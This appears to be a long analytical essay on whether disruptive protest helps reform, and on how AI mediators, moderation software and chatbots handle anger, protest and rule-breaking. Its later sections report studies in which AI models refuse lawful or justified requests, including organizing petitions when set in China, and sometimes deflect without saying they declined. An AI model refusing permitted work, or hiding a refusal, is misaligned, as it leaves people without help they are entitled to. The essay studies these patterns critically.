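Most Americans disliked the civil rights protests while they were happening. In a 1961 Gallup poll, 61% disapproved of what the Freedom Riders were doing, and 57% thought that sit-ins and "freedom buses" would hurt black people's chances of integration. In August 1963, 60% of those who had heard of the coming March on Washington had an unfavorable view of it. By 1964, 74% said that mass demonstrations were hurting the cause of racial equality, and in 1966, 63% had an unfavorable opinion of King.

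Yet in the same years Americans moved toward what the protesters wanted. In June 1963, 49% told Gallup they wanted Congress to give everyone the right to be served in hotels, restaurants and similar places. By early 1964, 61% did. The polls cannot show that the protests caused this change, since Kennedy's assassination and President Johnson's support for the bill also came between the two polls. But they do show that people can dislike a protest and still support its demand, and that most people may misjudge whether a protest is helping.

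In *The Activist's Dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) asked people about movements that used either moderate or "extreme" actions, meaning actions that seemed harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. Extreme actions lowered support for both the movement and its central cause, largely regardless of the participants' politics. The dilemma is that the same actions can effectively pressure institutions.

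An earlier version of that paper, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, counted inflammatory rhetoric as an extreme tactic, along with blocking traffic and damaging property. It found that extreme tactics in animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests reduced support because people identified less with the protesters. An AI that softened a campaign's language might therefore win it some sympathy. But the definition is so broad that the results don't show how much harm an insult does compared with a blocked road.

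Newer experiments have produced mixed results on whether disruptive protest reduces support for the cause as well as for the protesters. Schürmann, in *How Confrontational Protest Shapes Public Opinion*, found that blockades and symbolic attacks on art reduced support for climate protesters, particularly among left-leaning people, but did not change support for their policies. Vandeweerdt found that people who read about the Danish blockade against new motorways became slightly more likely to support building them, though their general concern about climate change stayed the same.

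In a survey experiment with more than 11,000 people in Germany, disruptive tactics lowered both concern about the climate and support for the protests. Whether the protest burdened bystanders personally made no difference. Violent policing also lowered support, even when the protesters had not disrupted anything, and especially among people who trusted the police. People who lived near earlier climate protests were less supportive of disruption.

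The finding about the police is hard to reconcile with the idea that repression wins sympathy for its victims. Perhaps people who trust the police assume that anyone officers hit deserved it. That is much easier to assume when reading a description than it was when watching film of troopers clubbing marchers at Selma. The protesters' grievance may also matter. The police in Birmingham were defending the segregation that the marchers opposed, while German police who clear a road are not obviously defending carbon emissions.

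All these experiments measure how strangers react to a single story. Real campaigns last for months, and their opponents may get tired of the disruption. *Evidence for the Effectiveness of Large-Scale Disruptive Protests* (Shuman, Cohen-Eick and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,004 Israelis four times during the 2023 protests against the government's plan to weaken the courts. The protests stayed nonviolent but came to include strikes and roadblocks. As they became more disruptive, weak opponents of the movement became more willing to support negotiation and compromise. Strong opponents did not, while people who had sympathized from the start took part more often.

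That is close to what King said direct action was for. But the whole country lived through the protests at once, so the researchers could not compare Israelis who experienced the disruption with Israelis who didn't. Some weak opponents may have moved toward compromise because they learned more about the plan or worried about the economy.

Reviews that include studies of real protests are more favorable to disruption than the experiments are. In 2025, researchers at the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication reviewed 50 recent studies of climate protest. According to Grist, they found that protests tended to move media coverage and public opinion toward the cause and did not seem to backfire, even when disruptive. One of the reviewers is an activist with Extinction Rebellion, which is a reason to check who chose the studies and how.

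Some of the harm may also be temporary. Social Change Lab, a London protest research group, studied the effects of activists disrupting the Grand National horse race. According to Commons Library's summary, public attitudes toward animals got worse at first, then improved over the next six months. An experiment that measured attitudes only on the first day would have missed the improvement.

### Do radicals help moderates?

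An unpopular group can still help a more popular one. The sociologist Herbert Haines, who made the first systematic study of this radical flank effect, looked at donations to civil rights organizations between 1957 and 1970. Outside donors gave much more to moderate groups as black militancy increased, which suggests that some donors wanted to strengthen an alternative to the radicals. Donations might also have grown because civil rights had become a more prominent issue.

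In *Radical Flank Effects*, Haines counts a group as radical if outsiders see its aims, language or tactics as less legitimate than those of its allies. By that standard, King was the radical in Birmingham in 1963 and a moderate a few years later, when the public compared him with advocates of Black Power.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested the effect in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about the climate. In each experiment, all participants read the same description of a moderate group, and some also read about a radical group in the same movement. Participants supported the moderates more when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property. Radical aims did not have this effect. Two of the three researchers had also worked on the activist's dilemma, and the two results are compatible because the radical group loses support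 for itself while making its moderate allies look more reasonable.

The effect has also appeared outside experiments. In November 2022, the group Just Stop Oil blocked a major road around London. Two weeks later, according to Grist, public support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, had risen. Social Change Lab's founder also worked on the study that measured this change. Nearly everyone in Britain could have heard about the blockade, leaving few unaware people to compare against, so a simple before-and-after comparison might have picked up the effect of some other event.

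Violence makes the benefit less certain. *The Radical Flank* describes two experiments in which people read fake newspaper articles about a movement that was peaceful, violent or divided between peaceful and violent wings. In the first, 485 people read about a British campaign for sustainable food at a university, and a radical wing increased support for the moderates. In the second, 455 people read about an American campaign against fracking, and the main result was less support for the radicals.

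Chamberlain and Madsen's 2025 literature review found that radical groups usually raise or lower support for moderates, and that many studies show an increase, according to University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*. Harm becomes more likely when the radicals use violence. Moderates can benefit even if people dislike the radicals, but only if people find the radicals' concerns understandable and think their actions stay within moral limits.

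Those limits vary from place to place. Hendrik Meyer, a researcher at Hamburg, suggests that Germans may find blocking cars as morally offensive as people elsewhere find violence. This could help explain why road blockades seem to have done more harm in Germany than in Britain. Such variation would also explain why the lunch-counter sit-ins are such a difficult case, since they offended white Southerners far more than they offended many Northerners.

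### From protest to policy

Public opinion is only one route to reform, and many researchers doubt that protest changes policy at all. In the studies that Biggs and Andrews review, researchers usually count the protests in a country or state in one year and look for new laws in the next. Most of these studies find no direct effect. Some skeptics say protest is too rare to matter beside political parties and public opinion, while others say protesters have too little power. One study of the Vietnam War found that big, disruptive demonstrations made Congress pay more attention to the war but reduced the votes for peace.

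Biggs and Andrews think that adding up protests across a whole country hides their effects, because a protest in one legislator's district may influence only that legislator. They examined whether sit-ins in 1960 led to desegregation in each of 334 Southern cities. They followed each city for two years, according to UNC-Chapel Hill's *Sociologists examine the power of protest to bring about social change*. They controlled for the strength of local civil rights organizations, the political climate and economic conditions, all of which might have produced both the sit-ins and the desegregation. The sit-ins still made desegregation much more likely.

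Protests and desegregation in nearby cities also helped. Some store owners seem to have given in before students reached them, so simply comparing a city that had sit-ins with a neighbor that had none would underestimate what the sit-ins achieved. Biggs and Andrews could not rule out every hidden difference between cities, but their study is the strongest statistical evidence that disruption won a civil rights reform. The students asked specific businesses for a specific change, and researchers could see whether they got it.

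The same study helps explain what mediators contributed. In Austin, Texas, the managers of Woolworth's and Kress, both national chains, would not desegregate unless locally owned stores joined them, because they feared being singled out as "Yankee Merchants". Each store might have preferred to settle but did not want to go first. Committees in several cities solved this by getting the stores to desegregate together, as nine businesses did in Durham, North Carolina. Established black leaders did most of the negotiating, and the students usually took no direct part.

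The effect of protest on governments is harder to study because many other things influence them. The British campaign Insulate Britain blocked roads to demand that the government insulate homes, and the public strongly disliked it. Members of Parliament mentioned insulation more often during and after the protests, and according to Grist, the government drew up plans in 2022 to insulate thousands of homes. But energy prices had soared by then, which gave ministers a strong reason to insulate homes even without the protests.

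There is also some evidence that violence has worked. The sociologist William Gamson studied American protest groups active before 1945 and found that "unruly groups", including some that used violence, succeeded more often than nonviolent ones. As Wasow points out, Gamson thought this might hold only where the public was willing to overlook the violence. The protests he studied were also not televised. Groups may find it easiest to fight when their opponents are already weak, in which case the violence was partly a sign that they were winning.

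Stephan and Chenoweth found the opposite when they compared campaigns around the world. Violent campaigns succeeded about 26% of the time and nonviolent ones about 53%. This comparison also has a selection problem, because people may take up arms mainly against governments that would crush a peaceful march. If so, violent campaigns fail more often partly because they face more repressive governments.

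Riots can lead governments to help the rioters, punish them, or do both. Wasow cites research linking the riots of the 1960s to higher welfare spending under some conditions and to early support for affirmative action. Other studies he cites link the riots to higher police spending.

He also cites Enos, Kaufman and Sands (2019), who studied the 1992 Los Angeles riot, in which more than 50 people died after a jury acquitted police officers who had beaten a black man, Rodney King. A month later, Californians voted on borrowing money for public schools and for universities, as they had two years earlier. The researchers focused on schools because many people associated them with the needs of poor black neighborhoods, and used universities as a comparison. Between the two votes, support for schools rose by about five points relative to support for universities in the part of Los Angeles around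 the riot, but hardly changed in other large California counties. The increase was bigger among black voters than white voters, and bigger close to where the riot began.

This result and Wasow's could both be right, even though they seem to conflict. Wasow measured how white people across the country voted for president, while Enos and colleagues measured how people near a riot voted on local needs. A riot could mobilize people nearby and still frighten voters as far away as Ohio. Enos and colleagues think most of the change came from supporters who registered and turned out to vote, and they found no sign that black residents had changed their minds about education. The study also can't separate the effect of the riot from that of the acquittal, which might have mobilized many of the same people without a riot.

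The Civil Rights Act of 1968 contained both kinds of response. It banned discrimination in most housing and made it a federal crime to cross state lines to incite a riot. President Johnson signed it a week after King's assassination, while some cities were still recovering from the riots. The Senate had already passed the bill in March, so the April riots cannot explain that vote, though they may have led the House of Representatives to act sooner.

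## How do present AI systems treat anger, protest and rule-breaking?

The makers of an AI that calms conflict have to decide what counts as calm. The four kinds of calming AI differ mainly in that choice.

| Design | What counts as success | What it has no reason to change |
|---|---|---|
| Hostility reducer | Less toxic or angry language | A polite defense of an unjust practice |
| Agreement seeker | A statement that the participants endorse | Harm to people outside the group |
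| Rule-keeper | No help with breaking rules | Harm that the rules allow |
| Violence-only de-escalator | Fewer threats and less physical harm | Anger, insults and nonviolent disruption |

A single ordinary chatbot might soften a tenant's angry letter, suggest a compromise with the landlord, and decline to explain how to get around a clause in the lease.

### Toxic words and exclamation marks

The AI mediators that Li and colleagues tested in December 2025 are a clear example of AI meant to reduce hostility. The researchers collected posts from Reddit forums known for heated arguments, including r/atheism and r/BlackLivesMatter. They kept 737 that seemed to contain flame wars (quarrels that escalate into personal attacks). Of these posts, 137 were about social justice.

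Each mediator assessed which claims were unfair and where the quarrel had escalated, and wrote a message meant to calm people down and acknowledge their concerns. The researchers inserted this message into the thread, and another language model, playing the users, wrote what might have come next. They then compared the new thread with the original by counting toxic words, capital letters and exclamation marks, and by scoring argumentativeness, the balance of disagreement and politeness.

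The mediators reduced toxic words but left most arguing in place, which would be good for reformers if it held for real people. But a person may get angrier, or leave, after a machine advises them to calm down. Li and colleagues note that models behave differently when they write both sides of a conversation.

The toxicity score is the rate of words on a list of negative terms, and someone describing a police killing may need such words. None of the four scores measures whether anyone answered the complaint that started the quarrel, so a thread in which the aggrieved person gave up could score very well.

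Li and colleagues also had a language model grade the mediators' texts against principles written for each conversation and checked by people. Most grades were around 8 out of 10, both on social justice and on other topics. The grades measure the quality of the texts, not their effect. Compared with human mediators, the AI systems wrote longer texts that were harder to read, asked fewer questions, and said "you" less often. Avoiding "you" makes a message less accusing, but Douglass relied on the word in his Fourth of July speech.

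Other systems reduce hostility by scoring messages so that a platform can hide or remove the worst ones. Google's Perspective software is designed to detect rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that are likely to make someone leave a discussion. Oh and Downey ran it on more than 1.8 million tweets about abortion from Ireland in 2018 and more than 6 million from the United States in 2020. It detected incivility better than intolerance, which they define as denying other people equal standing as citizens. It often missed misogynistic, homophobic and transphobic tweets that used humor or academic-sounding language. In both countries, it gave higher toxicity scores to tweets from women and from supporters of abortion rights.

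Those higher scores don't prove that the software made mistakes, because these users may have been ruder. If so, Perspective measured rudeness correctly, and the mistake is to treat rudeness as the harm. Oh and Downey want moderators to look for intolerance and leave incivility alone. This would protect angry campaigners better, but intolerance is harder for software to detect than swearing because people disagree about what counts as intolerant. The two sides of the abortion debate, for example, disagree about who is denying whose equal standing. Oh and Downey used word lists to identify intolerance, so they may also have missed some that was politely worded.

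Supporters of abortion rights won in Ireland anyway, with about 66% of the vote. Wichers partly credits a Citizens' Assembly of 99 randomly selected people, whose recommendations broke a political deadlock. The campaign had both angry tweets and calm deliberation, and we can't tell from the result which mattered more.

A platform that must act against abuse will probably lose less of the argument by offering to rephrase hostile messages than by deleting them. In *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024) used numerical representations of meaning to study 5 million political tweets from the United States, and found that removing the toxic ones distorted the content of the discussion. When Chen and Chen's models rewrote messages instead, the topics barely changed.

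Software that identifies good arguments can also exclude people. Carstens and Friess explain that programs that extract arguments from online discussions often discard stories and questions because they don't fit the expected structure of claims and reasons. Testimony, much of it storytelling, was among the abolitionists' best material. Carstens and Friess worry that such tools favor educated people, who are more likely to write in the expected structure.

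But they also cite evidence that frequent exposure to incivility on social media can make it seem normal and strengthen negative stereotypes of minorities, and that incivility lowers people's expectations that public discussion will achieve anything. So removing abuse may help some of the same people a crude filter silences. A fair test would have to count both the minority users who leave because of insults and those whose angry posts the filter removes.

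### How the Habermas Machine finds common ground

Google DeepMind named its Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who thought that people could reach mutual understanding through reasoned discussion. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works:

1. Up to five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
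2. A language model drafts a number of possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if it were counting votes, and shows the group the winning drafts.
5. The participants rank these drafts and write critiques of the winner.
6. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements. The participants rank them and then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

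The whole process takes about 15 minutes.

The vote-counting method greatly affects the result. The machine can use the Schulze method, which compares drafts two at a time. Suppose that, of five people, two most want to lower the voting age for all elections, two most want to keep it at 18, and one most wants to lower it for local elections only. If the other four all rank the local option second, it beats each rival by three votes to two and wins, even though it was only one person's first choice.

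An earlier version of the system tried several other ways of counting, including averaging everyone's predicted approval and counting only the person who liked a statement least. Choosing among these is a political decision about how much a minority should count, even though it looks technical.

Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those written by people acting as mediators, and the groups were less divided afterward. In surveys, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions by how many people held them, while the revised ones gave the minority extra weight. These results are evidence that a machine built to find agreement need not drown out dissent, at least when the dissenters are in the group and can write critiques.

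Wichers mainly objects to the goal. She argues that by treating convergence as proof that deliberation had worked, the designers decided before anyone logged on that democracy aims at consensus. A language model also generated the questions, and the researchers screened them to reduce the risk of offensive comments, so participants did not choose what to discuss. This may be the more serious problem for a reform movement, because its first task is often to get people to discuss a question they would rather avoid.

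The philosopher Henrik Skaug Sætra raises a related concern in CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*. Participants found the machine's statements more neutral than the human ones, and he fears that people who trust a statement's neutrality will examine its content less carefully. He also points out that the original study did not measure whether participants came to respect or understand one another. They may have agreed on wording without resolving their underlying disagreements.

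Tessler and colleagues answer part of this criticism in a paper they posted in January 2026 but first presented in April 2025, before Wichers's essay appeared. They say a group can find "common ground" without sharing an opinion. The group could produce a statement of where its members agree and disagree, which would set the agenda for a later meeting, or its members could accept a result because the process was fair. They describe the machine's statements as proposals that people can criticize or reject, and say AI should not manipulate anyone into agreement.

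This describes well what such a system could do, but the version Tessler and colleagues tested mostly wrote statements of what "we believe" and selected those that people were likely to endorse. To get an accurate account of a disagreement, the designers would need to reward accuracy even when nobody in the group liked the result. The researchers also acknowledge that in a very large group, selecting for endorsement might produce short, bland statements.

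They hope to include many more people by working in stages. A thousand residents could sit at a hundred virtual tables of ten, and the machine would look for agreement at each table, then among groups of tables, and finally among all of them. This would help include people who otherwise have no seat, but an opinion held by one person at every table might disappear in the first round, before anyone noticed that a hundred people shared it.

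Some researchers want AI to help people disagree. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) criticizes chatbots whose makers count it as success when users move toward the middle of an opinion scale. Someone who moves from 7 to 4 on immigration may have reconsidered, but may also be tired or deferring to a confident-sounding chatbot. The paper's prototype, CONSIDER, presents users with a serious opposing view and is meant to clarify what they value, whether or not their opinions change.

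In Japan, a new party called Team Mirai used a chatbot to explain its proposals and collect more than 6,000 suggestions from voters. Most other parties were promising to cut the consumption tax. Wichers reports that the chatbot helped Team Mirai find a large minority who doubted the cut was wise, and the party chose to represent them. It won 11 seats. The chatbot made a neglected disagreement easier to see, and the party and the voters decided what to do about it.

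### Rules that deserve no obedience

Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested whether AI models distinguish good rules from bad ones when someone asks for help with breaking them. They used a language model to write 1,290 requests, and people checked a sample. Some requests were about reasonable rules and served as a comparison. In the others, the rule had one of four defects:

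- The body that made it had no right to do so.
- The rule itself was unjust, arbitrary or obsolete.
- Officials applied a sound rule unfairly.
- The rule was sound, but this person had a compelling reason to break it.

In one case, a journalist asked how to get around an authoritarian government's censorship. One chatbot gave useful advice and another refused.

Eighteen model versions from seven families declined 75.4% of requests to get around indefensible rules. This figure includes responses that offered sympathy or suggested legal channels but did not help with the request. The models declined about 96% of requests to get around good rules, so the quality of the rule made a small difference.

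Some of the refusals had another explanation, since more than half of the requests about bad rules called for knowledge that could be dangerous in itself, such as how to defeat a security system. But the models also declined 59.6% of the requests that required no such knowledge.

In 57.5% of the cases with a bad rule, the model discussed whether the rule deserved to be obeyed. More than half of the refusals included such a discussion, so a user might read that a rule was probably unjust and then get no help with breaking it. These figures are probably too high, because the language model that classified the answers found such discussions more often than human reviewers did.

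OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models helped with about 10% of requests to evade bad rules, while xAI's Grok 4 helped with 58%. But Grok 4 also helped with a third of requests to evade good rules, and Pattison and colleagues conclude that it was more permissive and no better at telling bad rules from good ones. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude did best, though no model often helped users evade bad rules while rarely helping them evade good ones.

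These figures don't refute one reasonable argument for refusing, which is that a real assistant hears only one side and usually can't check it. Pattison and colleagues made sure that the facts in each request established the injustice. But a tenant who tells a real assistant that the landlord enforces a rule against nobody else may be right, mistaken or lying, and the assistant can't ask the neighbors. On the other hand, a lawyer or a friend also hears one side first, and can still give advice that depends on the facts being true.

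The study is also mostly about evasion, which differs from open protest. Pattison and colleagues included only requests for help with doing what a rule forbade, and excluded requests to draft a complaint or find a lawyer. Civil disobedience and collective rule-breaking, such as a walkout, were only two of 34 kinds of defect or exception. King opposed evading the law and told people to break unjust laws openly. Someone planning to do that mostly needs leaflets, training and bail money, and a model that won't help a person evade a rule might still help with those.

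Pattison and colleagues included only rules that a politically moderate observer would immediately recognize as unjust. That made the test fair to the models, but it left out rules that most people still defend, as many white Southerners defended segregation in 1955. Models that refuse to help against obviously bad rules seem unlikely to do better when people disagree about whether a rule is unjust.

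### Organizing a lawful protest

Results are very different when the request is legal. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, from September 2026, describes an experiment with 216 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activities. Some asked for help organizing other people, such as running a petition campaign, and others only for help expressing an opinion. Half supported the government and half opposed it. The researchers wrote each request in three versions, identical except for the names of the cities and the government. One was set in China, one in a foreign democracy such as the United States, and one in an invented place.

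| Models | Refusals, China | Refusals, foreign democracy | Refusals, invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four US-made models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Four Chinese-made models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |

The US-made models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, refused none of the requests set in a democracy, whether for organizing or criticism. This is the best available evidence against the idea that Western chatbots discourage protest as such. Their refusals in the Chinese version are harder to explain. The danger organizers face in China may have caused them, but the experiment can't confirm this.

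Kimi, a Chinese-made model, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When researchers changed the city names to Chinese ones, it refused and recommended official channels. Chinese-made models also refused over half of the requests to organize people in *support* of the government, compared with about a quarter of those that only expressed support. So the models were partly refusing to help people act together, whatever their aim.

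The same models refused 42% of requests that criticized a government without organizing anyone, though they could usually tell these apart from requests to mobilize people. When asked to classify the requests instead of helping with them, the three models that never declined to do so correctly labeled 95% of the critical requests as not mobilizing people.

When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, the Chinese-made models often deflected without openly refusing. Deflections made up 23% of their political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. A count of refusals alone would miss them, and the user might not realize the model had declined to answer. The experiment can't show whether Chinese regulation caused any of this, because the models also differ in their training data and in other ways.

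Together with *Blind Refusal*, these results suggest that a protest's legality affects whether US-made models help more than its disruptiveness does. The models help people plan a lawful march against a democratic government, but often decline once someone wants to break a rule. However, the studies used different models and kinds of request. *Blind Refusal* includes some open, unlawful protests but groups them with other justified exceptions, and the models helped with 22.7% of that whole group. Researchers could test the difference directly by giving models the same protest plan twice, once with a permit and once without.

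### What developers tell their models to do

Developers also publish guidance on how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, mostly explains the reasons for the behavior it describes and keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Claude should be even-handed toward people with different politics and treat the rule of law as one value to weigh among others. When aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, which here means not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI. This priority concerns who controls the model and does not require citizens to obey their governments.

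OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including human agency. Its models should serve what people value, within firm limits that OpenAI sets, and should ordinarily treat a person's instructions as the clearest sign of what that person values. A campaigner who asks for an angry speech should therefore get one, unless it crosses those limits.

These documents allow more conflict than an AI built to reduce hostility or follow rules strictly would. But they describe intended behavior, and a model may behave differently. The GPT models in *Blind Refusal* also predate OpenAI's revision, so the study can't show whether the new version made a difference. Even-handedness can also have unequal effects. If a model asks both sides to be patient, waiting may harm only one of them, as in Birmingham.

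### Watching only for violence

Nobody seems to have built an AI mediator that de-escalates only violence, though researchers have begun testing chatbots for violence in particular. The designers of such a mediator would have to decide whether property damage, such as broken windows, counts as violence.

*Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) describes the Elevate benchmark, which the Christchurch Call Foundation published in November. The foundation grew out of the response to a 2019 attack in New Zealand, in which a terrorist livestreamed his murder of 51 Muslim worshippers. It tested 11 chatbots to see how they respond when someone brings them a grievance, and whether the conversation could lead that person toward violence.

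The danger of people using chatbots to plan violence is real. In *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, Windeler and Rice cite the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. The attacker allegedly used ChatGPT to plan it, and OpenAI did not alert the local police, although its safety team had recommended doing so. The historical arguments for tension or disruption do not justify ignoring such a threat.

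Threats are hard to recognize. Douglass was speaking figuratively when he told his audience that the country needed fire. Most people with a grievance never hurt anyone, and a chatbot that treated every grievance as a warning sign would in effect be a hostility reducer. If a benchmark only penalizes chatbots for missing real threats, a developer can get a perfect score by making the chatbot end every angry conversation. A good test should also include many furious people who are planning a boycott at most, and penalize a chatbot for trying to calm them.

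## Which campaigns would a calming AI have dampened?

We can't test what an AI would have done in Flint in 1937 or Selma in 1965, but the records of these campaigns are detailed enough to consider the question. For each episode, we ask where an AI could have been involved (in the press, at a meeting, in a negotiation, or advising a campaigner), what its objective would have penalized, what it would then have done, and whether the campaign would have lost something it needed.

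In the Flint sit-down strike, an agreement seeker carrying proposals between General Motors (GM) and the union would have welcomed the truce of mid-January 1937 because both sides had endorsed it. The truce required the strikers to leave the plants before GM negotiated. The agreement seeker would have had no reason to ask what the union could do if the talks failed, so it would have urged the strikers to go and give up the stoppage that later won them recognition. A violence-only de-escalator would have kept the police away from the plants and let the strike continue, as Governor Murphy did.

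The test assumes that people use the AI and mostly do what it suggests. This probably overstates the AI's influence, since suffragettes who ignored Millicent Fawcett could have ignored an AI's advice too. An AI that edits a newspaper has more power than an adviser, because the writer can't overrule it. The test also assumes that each AI pursues its objective without the good sense a skilled human mediator might add.

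In the table, "loss" means the AI would probably have delayed or weakened the reform, "gain" means it would probably have hastened or strengthened it, and "little" means it would probably have made little difference. The word in parentheses is the confidence level. All 44 verdicts are judgments, and a reasonable reader could reverse many of those marked low-confidence.

| Episode | Where the AI stands | Hostility reducer | Agreement seeker | Rule-keeper | Violence-only de-escalator |
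|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British petitions and sugar boycott, 1787–92 | Advising campaigners and mediating in the Commons | Little (high) | Loss (low) | Little (high) | Little (high) |
| Garrison's *Liberator*, 1831 | Editing the newspaper | Loss (low) | Loss (medium) | Little (medium) | Little (high) |
| Jamaican revolt, 1831–32 | Advising the strikers | Little (medium) | Loss (medium) | Loss (medium) | Unclear (low) |
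| Suffragettes' window-smashing, 1912 | Advising the suffragettes | Little (medium) | Gain (low) | Gain (low) | Gain (low) |
| Suffragists' pact with Labour, 1912 | Mediating between suffragists and Liberals | Little (high) | Loss (low) | Little (high) | Little (high) |
| Flint sit-down strike, 1936–37 | Mediating between GM and the union | Little (medium) | Loss (medium) | Loss (high) | Gain (medium) |
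| Nashville sit-ins, 1960 | Advising students and the mayor's committee | Little (high) | Loss (medium) | Loss (high) | Gain (medium) |
| Freedom Rides, 1961 | Advising riders and the Justice Department | Little (high) | Loss (medium) | Unclear (low) | Unclear (low) |
| Birmingham, 1963 | Advising marchers and mediating with merchants | Little (medium) | Unclear (low) | Loss (high) | Loss (low) |
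| Selma, March 7, 1965 | Between the marchers and the troopers | Little (high) | Loss (medium) | Loss (medium) | Loss (medium) |
| West Virginia teachers' strike, 2018 | Advising the teachers | Little (high) | Loss (medium) | Loss (high) | Little (high) |

The hostility reducer does the least damage, because most of these campaigns did not get their power from rude language. The students in Nashville were already more polite than the people attacking them. The agreement seeker does the most damage, with losses in nine of the eleven episodes. In several of those nine, someone at the time proposed the compromise the AI would have favored, so there is a record of what the campaign would have given up by accepting it. In Nashville, for example, the proposed compromise was a lunch counter with a whites-only section.

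### The verdicts most open to doubt

An AI that reduced hostility would have toned down the first issue of Garrison's *The Liberator*, leaving Southern editors less to reprint in outrage. Abolitionists would probably have lost some attention in the North, but that could have been worth giving up if milder language had won over more readers. Confidence in this estimate is low because the movement also grew through polite petitions, which provoked slaveholders anyway.

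The 1912 row, on the suffragettes' window-smashing, is the best evidence in the table for a calming AI. By the suffragists' own count, the attacks lost the Conciliation Bill enough votes to defeat it. An adviser that talked the suffragettes out of the attacks would at least have removed an excuse for voting against the bill. The table lists all three gains as low because the Irish Nationalists had separate reasons to kill the bill, and it still had several stages to pass. The violence-only de-escalator helps here only if its designers count breaking windows as violence. The bill would have given the vote to far fewer women than the 1918 act did, so preventing the window-smashing might have brought a smaller reform sooner.

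The effect of a rule-keeping AI would have depended on whose rules it followed. The Freedom Riders were obeying the Supreme Court when police in Mississippi arrested them. An AI that put federal law first would have helped them plan the trip, but one that deferred to the officer on the spot would have told them to leave the waiting room. A strict rule-keeper could also have helped the abolitionists in 1835. If it had been sorting the mail in Charleston, it would have delivered their pamphlets, since the postmaster general admitted that he had no legal power to ban them.

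Rule-keeping can restrain the powerful when they break their own rules. At Flint, GM was disregarding the Wagner Act while the strikers were trespassing, and an AI that applied the rules evenly would have refused to help either side. But GM had lawyers and needed no help to keep refusing to bargain. Being denied help usually does more harm to the side with fewer other places to get it.

Samuel Sharpe planned a strike in Jamaica. An AI that de-escalated only violence would have left the strike alone but tried to prevent the killing on both sides. A peaceful strike would have cut exports, but it may not have frightened the slaveholders into accepting compensation, because they would have used force to break it, just as they used force every day to make people work.

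The answer therefore depends on whether whipping counts as violence. The definition used here covers all physical harm, legal or not. An AI that applied it consistently would have had to stop the whippings, and slavery in Jamaica could hardly have continued without them. If its designers had counted only rebellion as violence, the AI would have defended the plantations.

**Mediation in Birmingham.** In September 1962, Birmingham merchants promised to take down their segregation signs. An AI that sought agreement would have counted this as a success, but the merchants broke their promise. The agreement that Burke Marshall mediated in May 1963, while the marches continued, held. Marshall found demands that the merchants could meet, and software might do that well.

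The AI's effect would depend heavily on when its designers measured success. If they rewarded it on the day of the announcement, it would learn to get promises, whereas a reward based on whether the signs were still up six months later would give it a reason to ask for deadlines and to let the protesters keep their leverage.

### Who gets to rate the options?

The result an agreement-seeking AI reaches also depends on whose agreement it seeks. In this invented example, ten people in 1830 rate three policies on slavery from 1 (worst) to 7 (best). Seven are citizens comfortable with slavery, and three are abolitionists. The AI then runs the process again with ten enslaved people added.

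| | Status quo | Gradual emancipation | Immediate emancipation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 7 citizens | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Each of 3 abolitionists | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| **Mean of these 10** | **4.5** | **3.7** | **2.8** |
| Each of 10 enslaved people | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| **Mean of all 20** | **2.75** | **2.85** | **4.9** |

Without the enslaved people, the status quo has a mean of (7 × 6 + 3 × 1) ÷ 10, or 4.5, and wins. When they are included, immediate emancipation wins by a wide margin, even though nobody has changed their mind and the AI has done the same arithmetic.

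Averages can give too much influence to people who use extreme numbers, so a designer might prefer majority ranking, which compares the policies two at a time. In the first group, the status quo beats each alternative by seven votes to three. In the second, immediate emancipation beats each alternative by thirteen to seven. Majority ranking picks the same winners as averaging, and the choice of who may take part decides the result.

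Under averaging, three enslaved people are enough to change the outcome, because they care much more about ending slavery than the citizens care about keeping it. Majority ranking requires five, because it doesn't account for how strongly anyone feels.

A third method, which judges each policy by its lowest rating, seems designed to protect the worst-off. It picks gradual emancipation in both groups because that is the only policy nobody rates 1. The rule gives a citizen's horror of abolition the same weight as an enslaved person's horror of slavery. Henry Dundas also proposed gradual change when he added the word "gradually" to the Commons motion in 1792.

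Admitting enslaved people to a panel does not guarantee the right answer either. They were about one-eighth of the American population in 1860, so a representative national panel would have had seven free people for every enslaved one. The result would have depended on how many free people the abolitionists had already persuaded. In South Carolina and Mississippi, where enslaved people were a majority, a representative panel could have voted for emancipation at once, but slaveholders would have refused to join it.

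A designer in 1830 need not have been malicious to leave them out. Inviting "the citizens" would have been enough.

### The Citizens' Councils and their good manners

The hostility reducer has few losses, but it does nothing about well-mannered opponents. White Mississippians founded the first Citizens' Council in Indianola in July 1954, two months after the Supreme Court ruled against school segregation. By 1956 the Councils had between 250,000 and 300,000 members across the South, according to EBSCO's *White Citizens' Councils*.

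Facing History & Ourselves' *The White Citizens Councils* quotes the journalist David Halberstam, who described the councils' members as "the quintessence of the civic luncheon club". They invited ministers and academics to speak, and they avoided the Ku Klux Klan's hoods and reputation. South Carolina Encyclopedia's *Citizens' Councils* reports that the councils publicly renounced violence while encouraging organized economic pressure on black Southerners and on whites who sympathized with them.

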